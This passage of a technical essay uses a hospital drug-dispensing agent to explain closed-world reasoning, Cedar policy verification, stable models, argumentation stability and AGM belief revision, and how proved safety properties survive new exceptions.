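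Even E1 depends on a factual claim of this kind, that the record contains every real allergy. None of the three techniques provides evidence for such claims, so any evidence has to come from looking for further facts. The completion of a list that somebody wrote in an afternoon has the same form as the completion of a list based on thirty years of trials. McCarthy points out in his original paper that a program that has circumscribed some facts and made a plan can either carry out the plan at once or first look for facts that would change it.

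### Closing only part of the record

The hospital can use partial closure, which declares some predicates complete and leaves the rest open. McCarthy observed in 1984 that a database which does this needs a statement of which predicates it minimises.

*Actions over Core-closed Knowledge Bases* (Cauli, Ortiz and Piterman, 2022) uses partial closure to check the security of cloud systems before deployment. Engineers specify such a system in a configuration file. The paper treats the file as complete about the resources it declares, and leaves everything outside it open. This division is sensible because the declared resources are created from the file.

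Suppose every storage bucket must have a logging configuration, and the file declares a bucket without one. Under an open-world reading, this is not an error, because the requirement implies that the bucket has a logging configuration the file doesn't mention. If the file is treated as complete, the omission is an error. Cauli and colleagues can then ask whether any inputs could make a proposed change violate a security requirement.

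Closing a predicate gives extra conclusions, which new facts can remove. In an example from *Polynomial Rewritings from Expressive Description Logics with Closed Predicates to Variants* (2019), Alice must attend some course. If there are only two courses and she can't be attending the second, she attends the first. Adding a third course to the list removes that conclusion. Closing predicates can also make queries much harder to answer, as *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates* (2018) describes. Cauli and colleagues had earlier used a more expressive logic to imitate closed-world reasoning, found it too slow for cloud-scale systems, and switched to a simpler one.

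For patients' allergies, the hospital could adopt what Razniewski and colleagues call the partial completeness assumption, under which a record with at least one entry of a given kind has all of them, and a blank record is treated as unknown. A patient with a recorded penicillin allergy would count as having no other allergies. The survey reports that the assumption often holds in large knowledge bases, but it seems unreliable here, because a single entry may mean only that one drug once gave the patient a rash. It would be safer for a pharmacist to interview each patient and mark that patient's list as complete.

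### What it costs to leave the unknown open

Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the database does not settle is unknown rather than false. If someone asks whether Marie Curie was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer from the survey's database is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". Razniewski and colleagues point out that an open-world database of positive facts can never answer "no".

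This is a serious problem for the drug cabinet, because it opens when the answer is "no, the patient isn't allergic". In *Security Assessment for Cloud Services Through Semantic Reasoning*, Cauli and colleagues distinguish what *must* be true, given the recorded information, from what *may* be true. The paper explains that security engineers want to know both whether a protection must be present and whether a weakness may be. A cautious hospital agent would likewise withhold a drug from anybody who may be allergic to it. If its records list only allergies, and never their absence, it would withhold the drug from every patient.

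Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off, that a thousand patients have prescriptions for the same drug. Forty have a recorded allergy to it. A pharmacist has interviewed another 600, found no allergy to the drug, and marked their allergy lists as complete. The remaining 360 have blank records, but nine of them are allergic.

| How the agent reads the records | Doses released | Allergic patients who get the drug | Non-allergic patients who go without |
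|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for everyone | 960 | 9 | 0 |
| Closed for interviewed patients only | 600 | 0 | 351 |
| Open for everyone | 0 | 0 | 951 |

The middle row looks like the best policy if interviews are quick, although its zero holds only if the pharmacist made no mistakes. The harm from waiting also depends on the drug. A hay fever tablet can wait until the afternoon, but the same delay in giving an antibiotic could kill a patient with sepsis.

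None of these policies would have helped Ann. She had no allergies, so a pharmacist who asked about them would have correctly marked her list as complete. To protect her by the same method, the hospital would also have to leave *harm* open, so that the agent released a dose only when it could prove the dose harmless. But without H1 or a similar claim that the known dangers are the only ones, the agent could not prove any dose harmless, so it would never release one.

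## Which proved properties survive a new exception?

After Ann's injury, the hospital has to decide which of its old proofs it can still use. For many properties, it can decide without redoing the proof if it knows whether the new exception makes the agent release fewer doses or more.

### Fewer doses or more doses

When the hospital replaces E1 with E2, every dose that the agent releases under version 2 is one that it would also have released under version 1. E2 blocks everything that E1 blocked, and R releases a prescribed dose only if nothing blocks it.

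A restrictive exception only shrinks the set of released doses. S is a claim about every dose in that set, so it survives the exception if the hazard claim still holds. Suppose a drug runs short and the hospital blocks it for adults to reserve it for children. Nobody has learned anything new about harm, so H1 is as credible as before and S still follows, although the engineers may have to repair the machine-checked proof script. Ann's case, however, refuted H1, so S now needs H2 or another new hazard claim.

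Other properties point the opposite way. Say that a patient *needs* a dose if going without it would harm the patient. The hospital will want a supply property as well as a safety property:

- **N.** For every x, if Needed(x), then Released(x).

To prove N for version 1, the hospital needs to assume that every needed dose has a prescription and that no patient is allergic to a dose they need. E1 then gives not Blocked(x), and R gives Released(x). These steps use the halves of E1 and R that the safety proof did not use. Under E2 the proof fails, because a needed dose may interact with something. Carl, for example, has an infection that only one antibiotic can cure. The antibiotic interacts with his blood-pressure tablets, although at his low dose the interaction has no effect. Version 1 gave him the antibiotic, but version 2 withholds it.

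A permissive exception reverses all this. Under R2, the cardiac-arrest rule, every dose that went out before still goes out, so N survives, while S needs a new check. But the hospital has to check only the *added* doses. If it uses E2 and H2, one more premise is enough:

- For every x, if Arrest(x) and Harms(x), then Allergic(x) or Interacts(x).

Some properties can fail whether an exception adds actions or removes them. For example, "Patients with the same diagnosis get the same treatment" can fail if the agent releases one dose more or one dose fewer, so any new exception is a reason to check it again.

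### Where the direction argument breaks

Patients like Carl will soon lead the hospital to make an exception to its exception. Suppose a pharmacist may approve an interacting drug:

- **E3.** For every x, Blocked(x) if and only if Allergic(x), or Interacts(x) and not Approved(x).

One way to tell whether a new condition leads to more released doses or fewer is to count the "nots" between it and the release. Released depends on *not* Blocked, and Blocked depends on *not* Approved. The two negations cancel, so more approvals mean more released doses. If the hospital later lets an approval lapse when the patient's kidneys fail, that adds a third "not", so more lapses mean fewer released doses. A longer list of exceptions is therefore not always safer, because some exceptions cause more doses to be released.

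Rankings among rules make it harder to see how a new exception will change the conclusions. In an example from Antoniou and colleagues, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, each of which suggests it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, each of which suggests it isn't. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, so the logic concludes that the platypus is a mammal, even though neither rule outranks both opposing rules. If we add a third opposing rule, based on the platypus being venomous, its wording alone doesn't determine the effect. The conclusion disappears if no rule outranks the new one, but stands if the fur rule does.

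A restrictive exception can also cause a release. Many hospitals have a second-choice antibiotic for patients who can't take the first. If the agent releases the second whenever it blocks the first, each new reason to block the first leads to more releases of the second. S then survives only if the hazard claim covers the second antibiotic, including for patients who would not have received it before the exception was added.

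A similar problem arises over time. Suppose the agent blocks a sedative if the patient has had an opioid in the past six hours, and a new exception stops a patient's opioid at noon. The patient, in pain, takes strong painkillers of his own. At two o'clock the agent releases a sedative that version 1 would have blocked because of the noon dose. For any one request in any one situation, version 2 releases no more than version 1 does, but the two versions lead to different situations. S still survives if the hazard claim holds in every situation the new rules can lead to, but a pharmacist who studied only the situations that arose under version 1 has not shown that it does.

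The direction argument also assumes that the harm from a dose doesn't depend on the agent's other decisions. Some cancer drugs are tolerable only if the patient takes a second drug that protects healthy cells. An exception that blocks only the protective drug is restrictive, but it makes a released dose of the cancer drug harmful.

Finally, N already covers harm by omission, since a needed dose is one whose absence does harm. A hospital that wants to promise that no decision of the agent harms a patient has to prove both S and N, and a new exception can then break the proof whether it withholds a dose or releases one. Proving both may even be impossible. If a patient is allergic to the only antibiotic that could cure her sepsis, S requires the agent to withhold the dose and N requires the agent to release it. No exception list satisfies both, so somebody has to judge which harm is worse.

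### How Cedar builds in the direction

A policy language can prevent some of these surprises by limiting how rules combine. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is for writing rules about who may do what in an application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the language with TinyTodo, an imaginary to-do list app. One TinyTodo policy permits every user to create a list, and another forbids interns from doing so.

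Cedar allows a request if and only if

- the request satisfies at least one "permit" policy, and
- the request satisfies no "forbid" policy.

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, and a single forbid policy overrides any number of permit policies. For example, Cedar denies an intern's request to create a list.

Adding a forbid policy can only shrink the set of allowed requests. Any request that the enlarged policy set allows must satisfy a permit policy and no forbid policy. That permit policy must be an old one, because the only new policy is a forbid, so the old policy set allowed the request too. By a similar argument, adding a permit policy can only enlarge the set of allowed requests.

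No permit policy can override a forbid, so anyone who wants an exception to an exception has to edit the forbid itself. *AutoCedar* (2026), which is about having AI agents write such policies with guidance from a verifier, describes a policy as an effect, a scope, and optional "when" or "unless" conditions. Adding an "unless" to a permit restricts access, but adding one to a forbid can expand it. A reviewer can therefore usually find the dangerous edits by looking for a new "unless" in an old forbid.

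Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list seven properties that they proved in Lean. Three concern decisions:

- If a request satisfies any forbid policy, Cedar denies it.
- If a request satisfies no permit policy, Cedar denies it.
- If Cedar allows a request, the request satisfied some permit policy.

They also proved that the order of the policies makes no difference, so a hospital could add an exception anywhere in the file. Their other theorems are that the engine can safely skip policies irrelevant to a request, that policies accepted by Cedar's validator never cause type errors, and that every function terminates. The model is 1,673 lines long, and the proofs are 5,714 lines.

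These proofs are about the model. Customers run a separate engine written in Rust, which the team tests against the model every day with millions of random inputs. The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and the testing exposed another 21 in various components. Given the record of verified systems, it is reassuring that the team uses both proofs and testing.

If Cedar hits an error while evaluating a policy, it ignores that policy, which the Cedar documentation calls "skip-on-error". This errs towards denial when the policy is a permit, but removes the protection when it is a forbid. Suppose the hospital wants to block more unsafe doses, so it edits its allergy policy to forbid a dose when the drug interacts with a current medicine or the patient is allergic to the drug. Cedar evaluates conditions from left to right. If a patient's file has no list of current medicines, the interaction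 test raises an error and Cedar skips the whole policy, including the allergy test that used to work. The hospital therefore blocks fewer doses for these patients than it did before the edit.

The validator compares policies with a schema, which describes the data, and rejects any policy that reads an optional entry without first checking that the entry exists. But users don't have to run it, and the theorem about it covers only type errors in requests that fit the schema. A policy can still fail because of arithmetic overflow, for example.

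A program can also check whether a policy change only restricts access or only expands it. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses of Cedar policies, with proofs in Lean that each gives the right answer if the solver behind it is correct. One analysis determines whether a policy set allows everything that another allows and, if not, produces a specific request as a counterexample. A change is purely restrictive if the old set allows everything the new one does, and purely permissive if the new set allows everything the old one did. On Cedar's published example applications, the analysis queries took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. AWS advertises its analysis toolkit as a way to check whether a change grants unintended permissions and whether a new policy could accidentally deny all access.

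Such mistakes are easy to make. Cutler and colleagues rewrite two TinyTodo policies as one, intending to keep the rule that interns can't create lists. The new policy also stops interns from seeing which lists they own, and the analysis detects this error.

These analyses compare two policy sets on the same request and the same data, so they don't cover later situations. In TinyTodo, Andrew can share a list with the interns, which lets Aaron, an intern, read it. A policy that forbids sharing would prevent Aaron from reading it. But a policy that forbids removing people from a team would let Aaron keep reading the list after his internship ended. Both forbid policies pass the check as purely restrictive.

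### Learning a fact and adding a rule

Cedar gets a clear direction by keeping its rules simple. Logicians have asked what one can count on in nonmonotonic reasoning generally. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, write α |~ β for "if α, normally β". They regard the following principle as part of the minimum for anything worth calling a logic:

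- **Cautious monotonicity.** If α |~ β and α |~ γ, then α ∧ β |~ γ.

Confirming one expectation should not overturn any other. Suppose the hospital expects that a patient is not allergic to a prescribed drug and that the dose is harmless. If a pharmacist confirms that there is no allergy, the hospital should still expect the dose to be harmless. Together with a rule called Cut, this principle implies that learning an expected fact does not change one's expectations.

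Reiter's default logic can violate cautious monotonicity, as David Makinson showed. Suppose a system has two defaults, "normally p" and "if p or q, normally not p". Without any facts, only "normally p" can apply. It gives p, and therefore also "p or q". If "p or q" is then recorded as a fact, the other default can apply first and give "not p", so p is no longer a safe conclusion, even though the system had already inferred the new fact. Circumscription obeys cautious monotonicity, at least when all the models involved are finite.

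Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argue for a stronger principle:

- **Rational monotonicity.** If α |~ γ, and it is not the case that α |~ ¬β, then α ∧ β |~ γ.

Here it is enough that nobody expected the opposite of the new fact β, even if nobody expected β itself. If prescribed doses are normally harmless, and nothing suggests that patients with prescriptions are normally not left-handed, then a left-handed patient's prescribed dose is normally harmless too.

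Lehmann and Magidor proved that the systems with this property are those defined by ranking possible situations from most to least normal. In such a system, α |~ γ means that γ holds in all the most normal situations where α holds. The principle follows because, if nobody expected ¬β, some of the most normal α-situations satisfy β. The most normal situations with both α and β are therefore among the most normal α-situations, so γ holds in them.

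Ann's case is a good test of both principles. Nobody at the hospital had a view on whether patients normally take an interacting drug, so "no interaction" was not among its expectations. Under rational monotonicity, the hospital should therefore have kept expecting her dose to be harmless after learning about the second drug. Lehmann and Magidor defend this inference by arguing that it is sensible to assume that an extra condition has no influence when nothing is known about it. That assumption was sensible in Ann's case, but it was false. Rational monotonicity preserves conclusions by treating unlisted conditions as irrelevant, and a new exception shows that one of them is relevant.

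Both principles apply when someone learns a fact about a case while the rules stay the same. Kraus and colleagues distinguish hard constraints ("dogs are mammals"), rules about what is normal ("birds normally fly"), and facts about the case at hand. "Ben has an allergy" is a fact about the case, but "interactions block a dose" is a new rule, and neither principle guarantees that any conclusion survives adding it.

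The cautious system that Kraus and colleagues call **P** keeps all its conclusions when rules are added. A conclusion follows in **P** only if one can derive it from the stated rules in six fixed ways, and adding rules doesn't invalidate a derivation. But **P** concludes very little. From "prescribed doses are normally harmless" alone, one cannot derive in **P** that a left-handed patient's prescribed dose is normally harmless. A hospital that relied on **P** would never have to withdraw a conclusion because of a new rule, but it would seldom reach one about a real patient, whose file always contains details beyond those in the rules. Lehmann and Magidor considered this unacceptable and wanted a system that draws more conclusions, though such a system may have to withdraw some of them when a new exception is added.

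### Replacing rules and layering them

Engineers often tidy up a rule base between exceptions. They want to know that the tidied version will behave like the old one, both now and after any further exception.

The behaviour of a rule base written as a logic program is usually judged by its stable models. The test for whether a set J of statements is a stable model first deletes every rule that has a condition "not q" where q is in J, then drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. J is stable if it is the smallest set that satisfies the resulting rules.

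Compare two programs of one rule each:

- Released.
- Released if not Blocked.

Both programs have a single stable model, {Released}, so they behave the same in everyday use. If the statement "Blocked" is added, the unconditional program still releases the dose, with the stable model {Released, Blocked}, while the other withholds it. Cabalar's *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs* uses the same pair, with p and q in place of the hospital's words.

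Two programs are *strongly equivalent* if adding the same rules to both always gives programs with the same stable models. Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde (2001), in *Strongly equivalent logic programs*, showed how to test this without trying every addition. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when they have the same models in a logic called here-and-there, which is slightly weaker than classical logic. A model in this logic is a pair of sets (I, J), where I is part of J, such that J satisfies the program and I satisfies what is left after the deletions for J. The pair with I = J = {Blocked} is a model of "Released if not Blocked" but not of "Released", so these two programs are not strongly equivalent.

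*Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs* (2023) gives an example that passes the test. In the hospital's terms, one program contains the rule "Blocked if Allergic" and a constraint that rules out any model with an allergy and no block, while the other contains only the rule. The constraint stays redundant whatever exceptions the hospital adds, so the engineers can delete it without affecting any proof about the program's stable models.

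Strong equivalence covers an exception that only adds a rule, such as "Blocked if Interacts", but it may not cover one that overrides an old rule. *Exception-Based Knowledge Updates* (Slota and Leite, 2017) compares two strongly equivalent programs, one with the facts p and q, and the other with the fact p and the rule "q if p". If an update makes p false, q should remain true in the first program, which states it as a fact, but the second program has lost its only basis for q.

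A different result shows how far the effects of a new rule can spread. Vladimir Lifschitz and Hudson Turner proved the splitting theorem in 1994. Suppose one can divide a program into a bottom and a top so that no rule in the bottom mentions anything that the top's rules conclude. Then one can find all the stable models in two stages: solve the bottom, put each solution into the top, and solve that. For example:

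- Bottom: "Blocked if Allergic" and "Blocked if Interacts".
- Top: "Released if Prescribed and not Blocked" and "Billed if Released".

For Ann, the facts are Prescribed and Interacts. The bottom gives Blocked, so the release rule can't apply, and the top gives neither Released nor Billed.

Any property of blocking alone, such as "an allergy always blocks", depends only on the bottom, so the hospital can add the cardiac-arrest rule to the top and keep every proof of such a property. Proofs about the top may not survive a change to the bottom, because a new reason to block can change who gets a drug and who gets a bill. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the whole program has a stable model. If somebody adds a contradictory rule to the top, such as "release any dose that you have not released", the program may have none, even though the bottom alone still has one.

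### Conclusions that no further information can change

The results so far concern whole rule bases. An agent with one patient in front of it has a narrower question, which is whether anything it might still learn could change *this* decision. Researchers in argumentation, a branch of nonmonotonic reasoning that treats reasons as arguments attacking one another, call a conclusion stable if the answer is no. (Despite the name, this has little to do with stable models.)

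*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) starts from a fixed "universe" of arguments and the attacks among them. The current debate contains some of these arguments. A future debate keeps those and may add others from the universe. An argument is stable if it is acceptable in every future debate, or in none.

Take Ben's dose and a universe of three arguments:

- r: release the dose, because Ben has a prescription.
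- a: withhold it, because Ben has an allergy. This attacks r.
- t: the allergy entry belongs to another patient. This attacks a.

At present only r has been put forward. Four futures are possible: r alone, r with a, r with t, and all three. The agent should accept r in every case except r with a, where the objection is unanswered. So r is not stable, and a careful agent would ask about allergies before opening the cabinet. If somebody has already established t, only two futures remain, and r is stable because the agent should accept it in both.

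With 20 undecided arguments there are over a million futures. The difficulty of checking that none of them changes the answer depends on what counts as acceptable. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) lists this problem as coNP-complete under the most cautious standard definition (grounded semantics). A future that changes the answer is quick to verify once found, but ruling out all such futures can take exponential time with every known method. Deciding whether an open question is *relevant*, meaning that an answer could help to settle the matter, is NP-complete. Mailly and Rossit's upper bounds for some other definitions are higher.

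Mailly and Rossit describe an earlier shortcut by Testerink, Odekerken and Bex, intended for investigations of internet trade fraud. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of rules and statements. Every conclusion it classifies as stable is stable, but it misses some stable conclusions. This suits a drug cabinet, because a miss only leads to an unnecessary question.

The definitions limit what can change later. Testerink and colleagues allow new facts but keep the rules fixed. Mailly and Rossit allow new arguments, but only from a universe specified in advance. Before Ann's injury, the hospital's universe contained nothing about interactions. Once a pharmacist had ruled out an allergy, either method would have classified the decision to release her dose as stable.

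### Changes and properties compared

The table applies these results to the hospital. "Survives" means that the property still holds if the change does not alter the hazard claim or the set of needed doses, and if the harm from a dose does not depend on the agent's other decisions. "Recheck" means that the old proof no longer shows that the property holds.

| Change | No released dose harms | Every needed dose goes out | An allergy always blocks |
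|---|---|---|---|
| Block a drug in short supply | Survives | Fails if a patient needs the drug | Survives |
| Block interactions after Ann's injury | Fails with H1; follows again from H2 | Recheck the newly blocked doses | Survives |
| Release without a prescription in cardiac arrest | Recheck the added doses | Survives | Survives |
| Let pharmacists approve interacting drugs | Recheck the approved doses | Survives | Survives |
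| Let pharmacists approve a drug despite an allergy | Recheck the approved doses | Survives | Fails |
| Release a substitute whenever a drug is blocked | Recheck the substitute | Survives | Survives |
| Block an action that affects later situations | Recheck the new situations | Recheck | Survives |
| Swap some rules for strongly equivalent ones | Survives | Survives | Survives |

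## What must be given up when an exception contradicts the rules?

After Ann's injury, the hospital has the following statements on file, where a is her dose:

- R, E1 and H1, the three premises of the safety proof.
- Prescribed(a) and Released(a), from the doctor's order and the cabinet's log.
- Not Allergic(a), from her allergy tests.
- Interacts(a), from the list of drugs she takes.
- Harms(a), from the ward.

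These statements cannot all be true. H1, the hazard claim, is the obvious one to withdraw, but logic alone doesn't determine which one must go. The hospital could instead decide that the log is wrong and Ann was allergic. Belief revision, the theory of such choices, grew partly out of a puzzle about repealing laws.

### Repealing a law that nobody wrote

In *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) consider a legislature that wants to eliminate a consequence of its code. Suppose a hospital's by-laws state that nurses may enter the pharmacy, and that anyone who may enter the pharmacy may open the drug cabinet. Together they imply that nurses may open the cabinet, and the board wants to eliminate this permission. It can keep either by-law but not both, and rejecting the consequence doesn't determine which one to keep.

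Alchourrón and Makinson call each option a remainder, meaning a part of the code that doesn't imply the rejected statement but would if the legislature put back any regulation it had dropped. If the code implies the rejected statement only through regulations that each imply it on their own, there is just one remainder. Otherwise there are several, and a judge applying the code may not know which to use.

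They also distinguish derogation from abrogation. If the by-laws contained a third sentence, "nurses may open the cabinet", the board could abrogate it by striking it out, but the other two by-laws would still imply it. To derogate the sentence, the board must also remove enough of the other by-laws that those remaining no longer imply it. A hospital that deletes S, the safety property, from its brochure but keeps R, E1 and H1 has only abrogated S.

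A judge with several remainders doesn't have to choose between them if they all lead to the same verdict. If they don't, Alchourrón and Makinson suggest that the judge rank the regulations two at a time, for example by their dates or by the authority that issued them. This is easier than comparing whole remainders.

### Three operations and six postulates

The two then joined forces with Peter Gärdenfors, who had been working on belief and conditional sentences. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, set out what is now called the AGM theory. It represents what somebody believes as a belief set K, which contains all of its own logical consequences. If Cn(A) stands for the consequences of A, then K = Cn(K). There are three ways to change K:

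- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes beliefs until K no longer implies p.
- **Revision**, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to stay consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision from the other two:

- K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept that Ann's dose did harm, the hospital first stops believing that it was harmless and then adds the news.

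The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revision:

- **Closure.** K \* p = Cn(K \* p). The result contains all its consequences.
- **Success.** p ∈ K \* p. The result contains the news.
- **Inclusion.** K \* p ⊆ K + p. The result contains nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the news together.
- **Vacuity.** If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p. If the news contradicts nothing, add it and remove nothing.
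- **Consistency.** If p is consistent, so is K \* p.
- **Extensionality.** If p and q are logically equivalent, K \* p = K \* q. The wording of the news makes no difference.

Vacuity covers exceptions that don't contradict existing beliefs. If a pharmacist had noticed before the injury that Ann's two drugs interact, the hospital would have added Interacts(a), removed nothing, and still believed that her dose was harmless.

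Vacuity can also hide an exception. Dora is a new patient, and nobody has asked about her allergies yet. Her old doctor phones to warn that her prescribed dose would harm her, but doesn't explain why. The warning is consistent with everything the hospital believes, so the hospital adds it and removes nothing. But according to H1, a prescribed dose harms only allergic patients, so the hospital concludes that Dora is allergic. If the doctor was worried about an interaction, Dora's case is a counterexample to H1, but the hospital has recorded it as an allergy.

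Ann's case can't be filed that way, because the hospital already believes that she isn't allergic. K contains ¬Harms(a), so K + Harms(a) is contradictory and contains every sentence. Inclusion then rules nothing out, and vacuity doesn't apply. The other four postulates require only that the hospital accept the news, stay consistent, draw all the consequences of its beliefs and ignore how the news is worded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one operation that satisfies the AGM postulates discards everything except the news and its consequences whenever the news contradicts K. The hospital could therefore lose unrelated beliefs, such as its own address, on learning that Ann had been hurt. Later researchers added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the news.

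Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran write in *General Belief Revision* that the AGM framework "does not determine a unique revision function". It rules out some ways of responding to Ann's injury and leaves the hospital to choose among the others.

### Choosing what to keep

One might expect the best policy to be to keep as much as possible, by picking a single remainder of K and adding the news to it. This has an absurd result. The hospital believes that Ann's dose was harmless, so it also believes two weaker statements:

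- Ann's dose was harmless or Dora is allergic.
- Ann's dose was harmless or Dora is not allergic.

A remainder cannot contain both statements, because together they imply that Ann's dose was harmless. But it must contain one of them, because it is as large as possible. When the hospital adds that Ann's dose did harm, that statement and the new fact together imply an answer about Dora's allergies. The same argument works for any other question, so the hospital ends up with an answer to every question.

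At the other extreme, the hospital could keep only what *all* the remainders have in common, but it would then lose every belief that doesn't follow from the news. Alchourrón and colleagues chose a middle course, partial meet contraction. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the hospital keeps what those have in common. They proved that a contraction can be built this way exactly when it satisfies six matching postulates for contraction.

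"Best" still needs a meaning. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, that is, by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Write p < q for "q is more entrenched than p". Unless p is a logical truth, the rule for contraction is:

- Keep a belief q when contracting by p if and only if p < (p or q).

In Ann's case, p is "her dose was harmless", so "p or q" amounts to "if her dose was harmful, q is still true". The hospital keeps q if it believes that conditional more firmly than p.

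Gärdenfors generally advised keeping laws of nature rather than single facts, because laws explain more. That is sound advice in physics, but it could be bad advice in a hospital. H1 has the form of a law, and "Ann is not allergic" is a single fact, so a hospital that followed the advice would keep H1 and conclude that Ann's allergy tests were wrong. To get the right answer, the hospital has to rank a few well-checked facts about one patient above a general claim about all patients.

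The theory does not provide that ranking. Almeida and Casals (2026) find in their survey, *From Doyle to AGM*, that the field gives limited guidance on how to obtain such a ranking from users, data or experts. After examining an agent that diagnoses faults, *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* concludes that satisfying the AGM postulates takes strong assumptions, some of them unnatural.

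The ranking also affects claims that nobody had thought about. H1 implies H2, the weaker claim that a prescribed dose does harm only with an allergy *or an interaction*. K contains all its consequences, so it contained H2 before anyone at the hospital had considered interactions. Ann's case is compatible with H2. If the hospital ranks H2 high enough, H2 stays in K after the revision, and together with R and E2 it implies S again. The hospital would then have a new guarantee right after the accident, without having asked a pharmacologist whether there is a third danger.

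If Ann took her dose on a Tuesday, K also contains the claim that prescribed doses do harm only when the patient has an allergy or takes the dose on a Tuesday. Ann's case is compatible with that claim too. The hospital's support for both weaker claims was H1, which is false.

### When a conclusion loses its support

A belief base avoids this problem by listing only the statements that are held independently. Any other belief is a consequence of those statements and is dropped when it loses their support. Bases are also more practical. As Almeida and Casals explain, a base can be finite, while a belief set is usually infinite, although exact revision can still take impractically long in the worst case.

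The hospital's base before the news of the injury contains R, E1, H1, Prescribed(a), Released(a), not Allergic(a) and Interacts(a). To see what must go, look for the smallest groups of statements that imply ¬Harms(a). Sven Ove Hansson called these kernels, and *Local Diagnosis* sets out his definition: a kernel implies the unwanted statement, but no smaller part of the kernel does. Here there are three:

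- H1, Prescribed(a), not Allergic(a).
- H1, R, Released(a), not Allergic(a).
- H1, R, E1, Released(a).

The second group doesn't need the doctor's order, and the third doesn't need her test results either, because the same facts follow from R, E1 and the log by steps 2 and 3 of the safety proof.

An incision function removes at least one statement from every kernel. H1 is in all three kernels, so removing it is enough. If the hospital keeps H1, it must give up at least two other statements. It can drop "not Allergic(a)" along with R, E1 or Released(a), or it can drop Prescribed(a) along with R or Released(a). Choosing any of these five options means attributing the error to the agent or the paperwork.

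Giving up H1 removes only one statement, but this is a poor reason to choose it because the count depends on how the file is written. If a clerk had recorded all the facts about Ann in one long sentence, deleting that sentence would also remove the contradiction. The hospital should instead repeat the allergy test and count the tablets left in the cabinet. If these checks confirm the record, the hospital must give up H1.

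The hospital may be unable to choose between the two best options, for instance because the allergy test and the log both look unreliable. Partial meet contraction would then keep only what those options have in common, so the hospital would suspend H1, the test result and the log entry. Kernel contraction also allows some wasteful choices, such as removing H1 and the test result but keeping the log entry, even though removing H1 alone would be enough. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) states that the two methods give the same contractions on belief sets.

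S was derived from R, E1 and H1 and was never itself in the base, so giving up H1 also means giving up S. Ann's case would have refuted S anyway, but the base also loses claims that her case does not contradict, such as the claim that every released dose *except hers* is harmless. Minimising the abnormal cases would have preserved that claim.

The hospital must also give up H2, unless it held H2 separately. Suppose a committee at a second hospital had reviewed the evidence on interactions and entered H2 in the base next to H1. Before Ann's injury, the two hospitals had the same beliefs, because H1 implies H2. After it, the second hospital still has H2, while the first has no hazard claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such bases statically equivalent but not dynamically equivalent. The difference seems right, since only the second hospital had reviewed the evidence on interactions.

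Programs have tracked what supports each conclusion since Jon Doyle's truth maintenance systems of 1979. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) applies the idea to the long-term memory of AI agents with a system called StateGraph. When one remembered state changes, StateGraph looks for states that depended on it and stops the agent from relying on them. The difficult part is working out these dependencies from past interactions. A machine-checked proof already contains its dependencies, so the hospital's engineers can find every theorem that used H1.

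### Should a belief come back?

The most disputed AGM postulate concerns contraction:

- **Recovery.** K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. If one gives up p and then accepts it again, all the old beliefs return.

Suppose Ben gets a rash after his dose. While a dermatologist investigates, the hospital suspends its belief that the dose was harmless, so it must also give up H1. The rash turns out to be sunburn. Under Recovery, H1 comes back as soon as the hospital accepts that Ben's dose was harmless. With a belief base, only the statement about Ben comes back, and somebody has to reinstate H1 by hand.

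H1 comes back because K contains the sentence "if Ben's dose was harmless, then H1". This sentence is in every remainder. If it were missing from one, adding it would make that remainder imply that the dose was harmless. So the remainder would already imply:

- If "harmless implies H1" is true, then the dose was harmless.

But that sentence is enough to prove that the dose was harmless. If the dose wasn't harmless, "harmless implies H1" would be true automatically, because its condition is false, and the sentence would then imply that the dose was harmless, which is a contradiction. A remainder can't imply that the dose was harmless, so the conditional must already be in the remainder. The conditional brings H1 back, even though nobody at the hospital ever thought of it.

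This looks reasonable for Ben, because the only reason to doubt H1 has gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples where Recovery seems unreasonable. In the first, somebody reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for this is the novel. In the second, somebody stops believing that George is a criminal, and therefore also that he is a mass murderer. If this person then hears that George is a shoplifter, Recovery requires them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

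The hospital's case is like the Cleopatra example if it took H1 from a leaflet that turns out to be advertising. One harmless dose shouldn't lead it to trust the leaflet again.

Recovery is hard to avoid while K contains all its consequences. A seemingly weaker principle, core-retainment, allows a belief to be given up only if it contributes in some way to implying p, but on belief sets it implies Recovery. An alternative called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but for any two beliefs that aren't logical truths, giving up at least one of them requires giving up the other. A scholar who learns that her car isn't outside might have to stop believing that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. The encyclopedia, revised in July 2026, still describes the search for a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery as open.

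Recovery fails for belief bases, and this seems the better default for safety claims. Reinstating H1 by hand takes a meeting, but restoring it automatically after the hospital has lost its reason for believing it could lead to another case like Ann's.

### Can the safety property be made untouchable?

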